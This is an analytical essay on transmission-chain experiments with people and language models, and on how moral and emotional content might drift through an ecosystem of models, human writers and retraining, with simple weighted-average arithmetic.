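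Most chain experiments with stories have instead aimed to find which content people favour, as *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) concludes in its review of them. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, people passed on detailed accounts of routine events such as a restaurant meal. The accounts moved from particular actions toward general statements that someone ate at a restaurant. People simplified the accounts by reconstructing them, since the general statement wasn't in the first version.

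*Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) combines transmission chains with anthropological records. Bloodletting was one of the main treatments in Western medicine for centuries, and the paper considers three explanations: that it worked, that prestigious ancient physicians defended it, or that people find the idea appealing. The first two are insufficient because records describe bloodletting in many unrelated cultures, with different methods and for different illnesses.

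Miton and colleagues then ran three experiments in the United States, where doctors no longer use bloodletting as a general remedy. Stories with bloodletting lasted longer than stories with some other common treatments. Participants were more likely to move the cut toward the painful part of the body than away from it. Most of the cultures with usable records cut there at least sometimes. In the third experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting.

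The third experiment is the strongest evidence for reconstruction, because nobody could have copied the treatment from the original story. But the American participants had probably heard of bloodletting, so the idea may have come from their culture. Culture is a weaker explanation for why the cut moved to the painful part, because European doctors often took blood from elsewhere on the body.

In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026), participants worked out a solution to a task over several trials, then passed instructions to the next generation of participants. The researchers varied the look of the task to change how appealing certain solutions seemed. Costly solutions that had no effect could develop and persist because they were appealing.

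### Disgust in retold stories

In 2001, Heath, Bell and Sternberg studied urban legends, supposedly true stories such as the one about a rat in a soft drink. People said they were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions of a legend, and legends with more disgusting elements appeared on more urban legend websites. The study didn't use transmission chains, so its results concern what people choose to spread.

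Eriksson and Coultas ran transmission chains in 2014 with more and less disgusting versions of urban legends. The more disgusting versions had an advantage at all three stages: choosing which story to read, remembering it, and choosing whether to pass it on.

A larger experiment had a different result. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, recruited 1,080 people in Britain for 360 chains of three. He tested negative, disgusting and threatening content with pairs of stories that differed in one detail. In the disgusting version of a story about a hospital outbreak, the likely source was contaminated faeces. Negative and threatening details were passed on better than their neutral counterparts, but disgusting ones were not. One story isn't enough to settle whether disgust helps a detail survive, and a clinical detail about an outbreak may disgust people less than a rat in a drink.

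Disgust may also affect which moral norms a population preserves, and Buskell cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols for evidence of this. Moral content itself may have less of an advantage. In Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, people heard a creation story in a high- or low-prestige regional accent and then retold it. The accent affected what they remembered, but social, survival-related, emotionally negative and biologically strange content mattered more. The study also included moral content, which was not among the kinds that outweighed the accent.

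### Five human experiments, repeated with ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 the material from five earlier human studies. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. For each study, they ran five chains of three rounds. Every round used the same prompt, which asked for a shorter summary and allowed the model to omit information. The last column gives the estimated gap between the shares of the two kinds of detail that the model kept.

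| Material | Kept more often | Kept less often | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner party for the husband's boss | Wife cooks (fits a gender stereotype) | Wife goes out for drinks (doesn't fit) | 0.06 |
| A flight to Australia | Sitting near a man with a nasty cold | Moving to business class | 0.12 |
| A student's life | An affair with a professor | Waking up late | 0.32 |
| A report on running shoes and other products | A strap that can sprain an ankle | Fabric that may smell, or neutral facts | 0.52 |
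| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social or biologically strange details | Other details | 0.08 |

All five gaps were in the same direction as in the human studies. The flight story leaves unclear whether a man who takes an old woman's bag is helping her or stealing from her. Like people, ChatGPT mostly interpreted such ambiguous details negatively. Here the model changed the content, while the other results mainly concern what it left out.

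ChatGPT differed from people in two ways. It kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first round, while people had at first favoured details that broke the stereotype and switched only later in the chain. Later research suggested that people's early preference comes from the wish to communicate, not from memory. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that a model's bias can come only from its training text, so it would not be different early in the chain.

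The agreement with people is real but limited, because each test used few stories, and five runs of the same model on the same story are weak evidence about other stories. The largest gap may also have a simpler explanation. The shoe report was meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the shoes, so a warning about sprained ankles was the most useful thing in it. A good summary would keep the warning whether or not the writer had a bias toward threats. The human studies have the same problem, so people and models could agree because both judged the story sensibly.

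Every chain on a story began from the same text, so the experiment also can't show whether chains from different starting texts converge on an attractor. Most of the change happened in the first round, as it had with people, and the later versions were largely repeats. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce the biases.

They expected later models to keep most of these biases, since developers had little reason to remove any except gender stereotypes. Small tests with early versions of ChatGPT-4 still found gender stereotypes. Newer and longer chains give some indication of what has changed, but they used different texts and instructions.

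### Five properties compared

People and ChatGPT-3 both kept bad events more often than good ones. In the telephone-game chains of Perez and colleagues, however, insults disappeared and the text sometimes became more positive, even though one of the models was GPT-3.5, a close relative of the ChatGPT version that Acerbi and Stubbersfield used. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model can drop the rude words and still report something bad, as GPT-3.5 did with the veteran's angry comment, so it would be too simple to conclude that models are more positive than people.

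**Disgust.** The clearest apparent conflict is between the urban legends and Ghafouri and Ferrara's disgusted post, which kept its label in only 16% of chains after ten rounds. But the legends describe disgusting events, such as finding a rat in a drink, while the post expressed disgust at a company. Without the rat there is no story, whereas a summary of the post can leave out the disgust and still report the news. Acerbi and Stubbersfield didn't test disgust, so no comparison has yet used the same disgusting text for both people and models.

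Human chains often have three participants, so comparing them with Gemini's hundredth round would also exaggerate the difference. If Gemini's chains lost the disgust at a constant rate, about 58% of the posts would still have had it after three rounds (0.16^0.3).

**Certainty.** Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener texts moved toward moderate confidence, whereas the shortened arguments in Bartlett's chains suggest that people lose qualifications without adding new ones. This comparison is weak because Bartlett didn't rate how certain his texts sounded. An experiment could pass the same ten sweetener texts through chains of people and check whether the extreme ones become milder.

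**Simplification.** People forget, so they shorten what they pass on even if nobody asks them to. Whether a model does so depends largely on the prompt, so it is better to compare what replaces the lost detail than to compare length. The restaurant accounts that people passed on became general descriptions of familiar events. When models passed on Ghafouri and Ferrara's account of a disagreement about data, it often became a list of trade-offs. Particulars gave way to a familiar pattern in both cases, but people used the pattern of an ordinary meal and models used planners' headings.

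**Stereotypes.** By the end of the chains, both people and ChatGPT-3 favoured details that fit the stereotype, but the model's gap was only about six percentage points and came from one story. This is also the bias developers have most reason to change through tuning. A later model might show no gap, or even favour details that break the stereotype, while still keeping threats. A single score for "human-like bias" would hide that change by averaging the two biases.

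### Is instruction tuning the cause?

Instruction tuning may explain the missing disgust. People who rate a model's answers tend to reward calm and helpful ones, which could teach the model to remove contempt. Base models learn from unfiltered human text, which includes many urban legends.

The evidence so far is mixed. Tuning alone can't explain why ChatGPT-3 resembled people and later models don't, because OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on human feedback when it was first released in 2022. Perez and colleagues found that tuning barely changed the level at which toxicity settled, so their base models were already drifting toward low toxicity, though they didn't measure disgust.

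A proper test needs a base model and its tuned version, which rules out Gemini because Google hasn't released its base model. An open family such as OLMo 3 would do, provided that its tuned model also removes disgust. The base model may ignore an instruction to summarise, so both versions should get the same prompt, made of a few worked examples of neutral summaries. The chains would carry four kinds of text:

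| | Disgusting | Neutral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An event in a story | A diner finds a maggot in the soup | A diner finds a hair in the soup |
| The writer's reaction to a wrong | "What they did to those animals turned my stomach" | "What they did to those animals was against the rules" |

If tuning removes moral disgust, the tuned model should lose it faster than the base model, though it may still mention the maggot. If summarising removes it, both models should lose it at similar rates. Running the same texts through chains of three people would show whether either model drifts as people do. The neutral counterparts matter because a summary of a text about animals might omit the last sentence simply to save space.

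Worked examples can have their own tone, so the researchers should use several sets. They should also run the tuned model with an ordinary instruction, since that is how people use it. A result that appears only with worked examples wouldn't explain what happened in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains.

### What model chains can teach about people

Model chains are cheap to repeat. Acerbi paid each of his 1,080 participants £0.48, or about £520 in total. At that rate, the 90,000 rewrites in Perez and colleagues' telephone-game chains would have cost about £43,000, if researchers could recruit that many people. Researchers can use models to try many stories, wordings and starting points, then run human chains for only the few that look informative.

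Experimenters can also control models more precisely than they can control people. They can run the same model twice from the same text, change only the instruction, or compare versions before and after tuning. And because models have the text in front of them, bias in a model chain can arise without forgetting.

The implications of the bias for human minds are less clear. Attraction theorists often trace human biases to evolved psychology, such as a tendency to notice threats. A model has no such history, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute its biases to training text that biased people wrote and selected. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) takes this as a sign that the biases found in the laboratory also operate in real culture. That inference is reasonable, but it gives no independent evidence about what causes the biases. A model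 trained on stories that spread because of prestige would reproduce their content just as well.

The training text is also mostly Western, as Perez and colleagues warn in their paper on simulated cultures. This matters for attraction theory because the theory's main evidence comes from similarities between unrelated societies. If a model shares a tendency with Americans, the model may have learned it from them.

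A fixed-model chain also has the same participant in every round, whereas people differ. In the same paper, Perez and colleagues gave half of a simulated group a creative personality and half an uncreative one. The mixed group behaved more like the all-creative group than like a midpoint between the all-creative and all-uncreative groups, although five simulations per condition are too few to be sure. Averaging the behaviour of chains whose participants are all alike could therefore give the wrong result for a mixed population.

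Models also lack a memory that distorts what it stores. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) substituted a shared text store, in which a program gradually corrupted the letters and deleted each entry after about 16 cycles. Three model agents with no memory between turns used the store for 100 cycles. They invented stories, names and filing systems, and some themes outlasted the entries that first contained them. Jones and Hauert interpret this as culture in Sperber's sense, in which agents keep rebuilding what would otherwise disappear. But an agent can also copy an invented name letter for letter before it decays, the kind of faithful transmission that Boyd and Richerson's models assume. Planting a slightly wrong name in the store and seeing whether the agents restore or adopt it would help distinguish rebuilding from copying.

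Motives are the hardest part of a human chain to reproduce with models. In Eriksson and Coultas's experiments, disgusting legends had an advantage when people chose what to read, when they recalled it, and when they chose what to pass on. A model in a chain chooses neither what to read nor what to pass on, because the program gives it a text and requires an answer. Telling it to imagine sharing gossip with a friend would only test its predictions of what a gossip would say.

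## Can a chain forecast what an ecosystem of models will drift toward?

A chain can only partly forecast what an ecosystem of models will drift toward. A chain of one model under one instruction shows where that model takes a text and how quickly. In an ecosystem where many models and people rewrite each other's text, the drift also depends on how much of the rewriting each model does, how much new text people write, which versions spread, and what developers train their next models on. Nobody has measured all of this for moral content, but simple arithmetic shows how these factors combine, and recent experiments test some of them.

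### What a single chain leaves out

Suppose a reporter writes about a town that may close its centre to cars, and quotes a resident who calls the plan unfair. A chain experiment would put the article through one model a hundred times. On the internet, things would go differently:

- One website's model shortens the article, and another company's model translates it.
- Other reporters visit the town and write articles of their own.
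- Editors, readers and ranking software decide which versions spread.
- Fifty websites copy one summary, while nobody copies another.
- Developers train a later model on some of the results.

Old versions also stay available in an ecosystem, whereas in a chain each version disappears once the next one exists. *TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a world in which model agents with limited lifespans leave written objects for later agents to read and build on. The objects formed branching lines of descent, which can't form in a single-file chain.

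### A weighted average

The simplest way to combine several sources is to let them take turns at random. Each source i does a share wᵢ of the steps. When its turn comes, it moves the text's score x a fraction kᵢ of the way toward its own position pᵢ. The fraction is its pull per step. The average change in one step is then

Σ wᵢkᵢ(pᵢ − x)

and this is zero when

x = Σ wᵢkᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢkᵢ

So the average settles at a weighted average of the positions, where each source's weight is its share times its pull.

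Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how far an article treats an issue as a matter of fairness. Model A tends to remove fairness framing, with a position of 0 and a pull of 0.3. Model B tends to add it, with a position of 1 and a pull of 0.1. If each model does half of the rewriting, the average score settles at 0.25, where a rewrite by A lowers it by 0.075 (0.3 × 0.25) and a rewrite by B raises it by 0.075 (0.1 × 0.75). Model B would have to do three times as much rewriting as A to bring the average up to 0.5.

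A newly written human text has a pull of 1, because its author doesn't start from the text already in circulation. In the earlier example, each rewrite by the model removes about 2% of a text's remaining distance from 0.5, so the model's position is 0.5 and its pull is 0.02. The table gives the endpoint for this model and for one with the same position but a pull of 0.3, assuming people's own writing averages 0.9.

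| Share of new human text | Model with a pull of 0.02 | Model with a pull of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With 20% human text, the average text has been rewritten only four times since a person last wrote one from scratch. Four rewrites by the slow model change little, while four by the fast model move the text about three quarters of the way to where that model settles. An accurate forecast therefore depends as much on how quickly each model moves text as on where the model settles.

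Most published measurements can't be used to estimate a model's pull. Over fifty rounds, a model with a pull of 0.1 erases 99.5% of the starting difference, and one with a pull of 0.3 erases practically all of it. Both would appear as attractors with a strength of about 1, although the second has three times the weight in a mixture. Measuring over a few rounds would distinguish them.

The formula assumes that each source has a single position, that this position never changes, that the source's pull is the same whatever the text's current position, and that who takes the next turn does not depend on what the text currently contains. Each of these assumptions fails in some cases.

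### Readers who choose, and summaries that everyone copies

Readers can change the average score of the articles in circulation by republishing some more than others, even if no one changes a text. Suppose half of the articles score 0.2 and half score 0.8, and readers republish the higher-scoring ones one and a half times as often. After five rounds of republishing, 88% of the copies are of higher-scoring articles, and the average has risen from 0.5 to 0.73. A chain would show no drift, since no model altered anything.

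Selection can also favour one model's output. If readers republished model B's versions twice as often as model A's, B's share would rise from a half to two thirds and the endpoint from 0.25 to 0.4. Readers in Wu and Piper's survey preferred GPT-4o's story morals to human-written ones, so such selection could well favour models over human authors.

Branching is harder to see because it can leave the average unchanged. Take the earlier example, in which each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping a text's one remark about unfairness. In 100 separate chains of ten rewrites, about 60 would still have the remark, and almost any repeat of the experiment would give a similar number. Now suppose 100 websites each rewrite the same summary, which has already been through nine rewrites. There is a 63% chance that the summary still has the remark, in which case about 95 of the websites will have it too.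 Otherwise none will. The expected number is still 60, but no actual result would be near 60. A single news story has only one history, so the average over many chains may be a poor forecast for it even when the average is accurate.

### Do mixtures settle in between?

The formula is exact in one case, which comes from the theory of iterated learning. In the example of two rules about lying, the learners sample, and each hears one verdict that is typical 90% of the time. If half of them consider the rules equally likely and the other half give rule A a prior of 0.99, the average prior for A is about 0.75, but a chain that picks learners at random from the two groups settles at 0.85.

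The near-certain learners have more influence because they barely respond to evidence. An undecided learner adopts A 82% of the time if her teacher holds A and 18% of the time if he holds B. Her teacher's view shifts her chance of adopting A by 64 points, so her pull is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A near-certain learner adopts A 99% of the time with a teacher who holds A and 92% with one who holds B, so her pull is 0.93. With these pulls and the two priors as positions, the formula gives 0.85. Even if only one learner in ten is near-certain, the chain settles at 0.61, above the average prior of 0.55.

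This fits the 2018 simulations in *When extremists win*. A language model with a very firm tendency on some moral question, perhaps because its developers trained it to be firm, would be the equivalent of a near-certain learner. It could influence a text's position more than several models that mostly leave that position alone, even if it did less of the rewriting.

Perez and colleagues ran a small test of chains that mix real models. They compared chains of only Llama 3 8B, chains of only Mistral 7B, and two kinds of mixed chain, one starting with each model. The mixed chains often, but not always, settled between the two single-model chains on toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

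The exceptions are a problem for the formula, because a weighted average can't lie outside the values that go into it. Some may be measurement errors, because the fitted lines locate weak attractors poorly and can't represent the two peaks in Llama 3 8B's positivity scores. But the models may really interact. Each was measured on its own output, and the other model's text may contain things that it would never have written and that it handles differently. Ko and Geiping's debates also suggest interaction, since the models' replies moved off the line between their usual endpoints.

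The result also depends on which model goes last. If models A and B from the first example strictly alternate, the text settles at 0.27 after B's turns and 0.19 after A's. Someone who reads only the final round will get one of these values and may mistake it for the mixture's position.

### Models talking with no outside text

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied groups of models with no outside contact. In the basic set-up, three copies of one model talked to each other for up to 1,000 rounds, with no topic, roles or goals. Each copy saw the recent messages and a selection of older ones. They used ten models in all, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

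Kong and colleagues divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds, converted each block into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and measured the distance between blocks. Identical meanings have a distance of 0. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten, although the models kept using new words. Discussions on Reddit ranged about 0.14 further than model conversations on the same topics. They call this pattern semantic collapse. It occurs while the models' parameters stay fixed.

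The evidence is good for a narrow range but weaker for an attractor. Every conversation in the basic set-up began from nearly the same empty instructions, and the main measure is how far each one moved from its own beginning. To find an attractor, researchers would have to start conversations in very different places and see whether they come together.

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen ways to widen the range. Two of them resemble an ecosystem: mixing models from different families in one conversation, and inserting unrelated material every 30 rounds. Neither reliably helped. Occasional outside material may do so little because its effect fades. By the formula, if the models' pull is 0.1 per round, only 4% of a disturbance is left after 30 rounds. The models can also still see the earlier conversation, so the inserted material doesn't replace the old text as a new article would. However,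 most of these conditions had only three runs per model, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

A single model that read only its own output showed the same early movement and later slowing as the groups did. This is encouraging for forecasting from chains, because it suggests the overall pattern may not depend on having several agents. The researchers used the first 50 rounds to predict how far each model's conversations would move from their start before leveling off. The predictions were off by 0.06 on average, about a third of the typical distance, so they are useful only as a rough guide.

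The models didn't all drift the same way. Kong and colleagues compared the first and last 30 rounds along several hand-built scales, such as individualism against collectivism:

| Scale | Direction of drift |
|---|---|
| Statements or questions | All four models moved toward questions |
| Individualism or collectivism | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward collectivism, GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 toward individualism |
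| Equality or hierarchy | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini moved in opposite directions; the other two showed no reliable change |
| Emotional warmth or detachment | GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward detachment, the other three toward warmth |

These scales come closer to measuring moral content than anything else in the study, and they suggest that the direction of an ecosystem's drift would depend on whose models write most of the text. But nobody rated the conversations for values. Each scale is a direction in the embedding space, so a group that simply starts calling itself "we" might score as more collectivist.

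### Where people enter the chain

In a real ecosystem, people add new articles, but they also plan, edit and comment on text that models write. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which of these jobs a person does. Each chain produced a short story in six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. Each stage received the output of the one before. In some chains people did everything, in others GPT-4 Turbo did everything, and in four mixed versions people did one kind of job and the model did the rest. There were 333 human contributors.

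The researchers measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between a story and the others written from the same prompt under the same conditions.

| Who did the work | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.53 |
| Model, with people revising | 0.40 |
| Model, with a person planning | 0.36 |
| Model, with a person writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Model, with people reviewing | 0.21 |
| Model only | 0.19 |

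Readers rated the model's stories as more creative than those written by people (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale). An editor who picked the best-rated stories one at a time would tend to choose the model's, which would reduce the variety of the whole collection.

The results also show that the same model, given the same instructions, can affect different parts of a text differently. When a person wrote the draft, its diversity was about 0.35, and two rounds of model review and revision removed roughly half of its advantage over the model-only chains. When a person wrote only the plan, the model's draft had a diversity of about 0.40, and the same two rounds removed only about a fifth of the advantage.

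A likely reason is that the model mostly reworded and elaborated the story when it revised, while people more often removed or transformed parts of it. Li and colleagues found this by having another language model label the changes in each chain. A person's plan decides what happens in the story, and rewording leaves that in place. When a person drafts from the model's plan, more of what they add is in the wording, which the model then changes. If this holds for moral content, a human decision about who was wronged might survive revision better than the words a human chose to condemn the wrong. Ghafouri and Ferrara's summarising chains lost both kinds of content, so the advantage could disappear under a different instruction.

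The experiment also casts doubt on giving all human text a pull of 1. People who revised the model's drafts twice closed a little under two thirds of the diversity gap to the people-only chains, a pull of about 0.4 per revision. This figure is rough because diversity is a property of a collection of stories, not of one text. If human contributions in the earlier example had a pull of 0.4, the slow model's endpoint would be 0.57 instead of 0.63 with 1% human work, and 0.83 instead of 0.87 with 20%. An ecosystem with many human editors and few human authors would drift further than its share of human work suggests.

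### When the models change too

Retraining can move the models' positions, because text that has already drifted becomes the next model's training data. Kong and colleagues point out that text from interacting models may have lost variety before any training on it begins, so the effects of interaction and retraining could add up.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* measured the speed of such a loop using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Depending on the run, each generation learned from everything the previous one had written, from a random 70% of it, or from the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

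The random filter made almost no difference. With the quality filter, the measure of how regularly similar meanings take similar forms was 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.31 without a filter. The researchers also fitted a curve to the size of the change between generations. Without a filter, the changes shrank at a rate of 0.18 per generation, which corresponds to a pull of about 0.16. At that rate, 95% of the drift would be complete by generation 17. With the quality filter, the rate was 0.09, so reaching 95% would take about 33 generations.

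These rates should be treated with caution, because not every property followed the curve. At a rate of 0.18, the changes in generations 8 to 10 should be about a third the size of those in generations 2 and 3. But the share of regular English verb forms (the unfiltered models came to write "wringed" for "wrung") rose by about 0.025 per generation early on and was still rising by 0.023 when the experiment stopped.

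The quality filter changed the path of the drift as well as its pace. If it had only halved the speed, the measure in the filtered run at generation 10 should have matched the unfiltered run's 0.44 at generation 5. It was 0.48 instead, after reaching 0.51 earlier, higher than the unfiltered run ever went. But this filter checked whether a text was informative and consistent, and a text that has lost its only objection on grounds of fairness can pass both checks.

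The experiment measured grammar, not moral content, but the order of the losses may hint at how moral content would drift. Sentence types that depend on the situation and the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence structures lasted nearly nine. People often use rhetorical questions to accuse ("Who would do that to a child?"). Rare types also lost far more of their variety than common ones. If moral considerations followed the same pattern, unusual ones would disappear before common ones, but no one has checked.

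This loop is close to a worst case, since no new human text enters it after the start. In 2024, researchers disagreed about how much that matters. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on model output permanently lose the rare parts of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers can avoid this collapse by adding each generation's text to the existing data instead of replacing that data. Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "model collapse", for which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had counted eight definitions by 2025.

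Under the weighted average, a steady bias moves the pool further if new text replaces the old than if developers keep everything. Suppose the pull is 0.16 per generation and each generation writes as much text as the original human collection contained. With replacement, only 17% of the starting distance from the model's position remains after ten generations. If developers keep everything, 71% remains for the pool as a whole, even though the human originals are by then only one eleventh of it. Each new batch is a smaller part of the pool and moves it less. The pool keeps drifting in this calculation, but halving the remaining distance would take hundreds of generations.

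### Readers whose own views move

All the forecasts so far assume that people's writing stays at 0.9 whatever they read. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and one that argued from utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being.

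In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without a model. The researchers used a method that estimates a person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, so a rise in one needn't mean a fall in the other.

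Each version raised the inclination it argued for and left the other about the same. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies.

The results are strong evidence that conversation with a model can change moral judgements, but they probably overstate the effect of ordinary reading. The models argued consistently for one theory, while most model-written text on the internet does not. People also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the change that lasted for two weeks may be due to people remembering their earlier conclusions about them.

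The effect on a forecast depends on how much of people's views comes from elsewhere. Suppose the average human writer's position is a mixture of 0.9, which stands for everything that circulating text doesn't influence, and the current average of the text in circulation. With the slow model from before, the endpoints are:

| Part of writers' position that text doesn't influence | 1% new human text | 20% new human text |
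|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moderate influence hardly changes the endpoint. But if people took their views entirely from the text they read, the system would end at the model's position however much they wrote, because only that position would be fixed. The real situation is presumably somewhere between, since people also learn from their own experience, from each other and from old books. Kong and colleagues leave open whether these sources will keep supplying independent variation or will weaken as models mediate more of what people read. The answer depends on whether small shifts like those in Lyu and colleagues' experiment fade between conversations or accumulate over hundreds of them. Their data cover only one round of discussion and the fading over two weeks.
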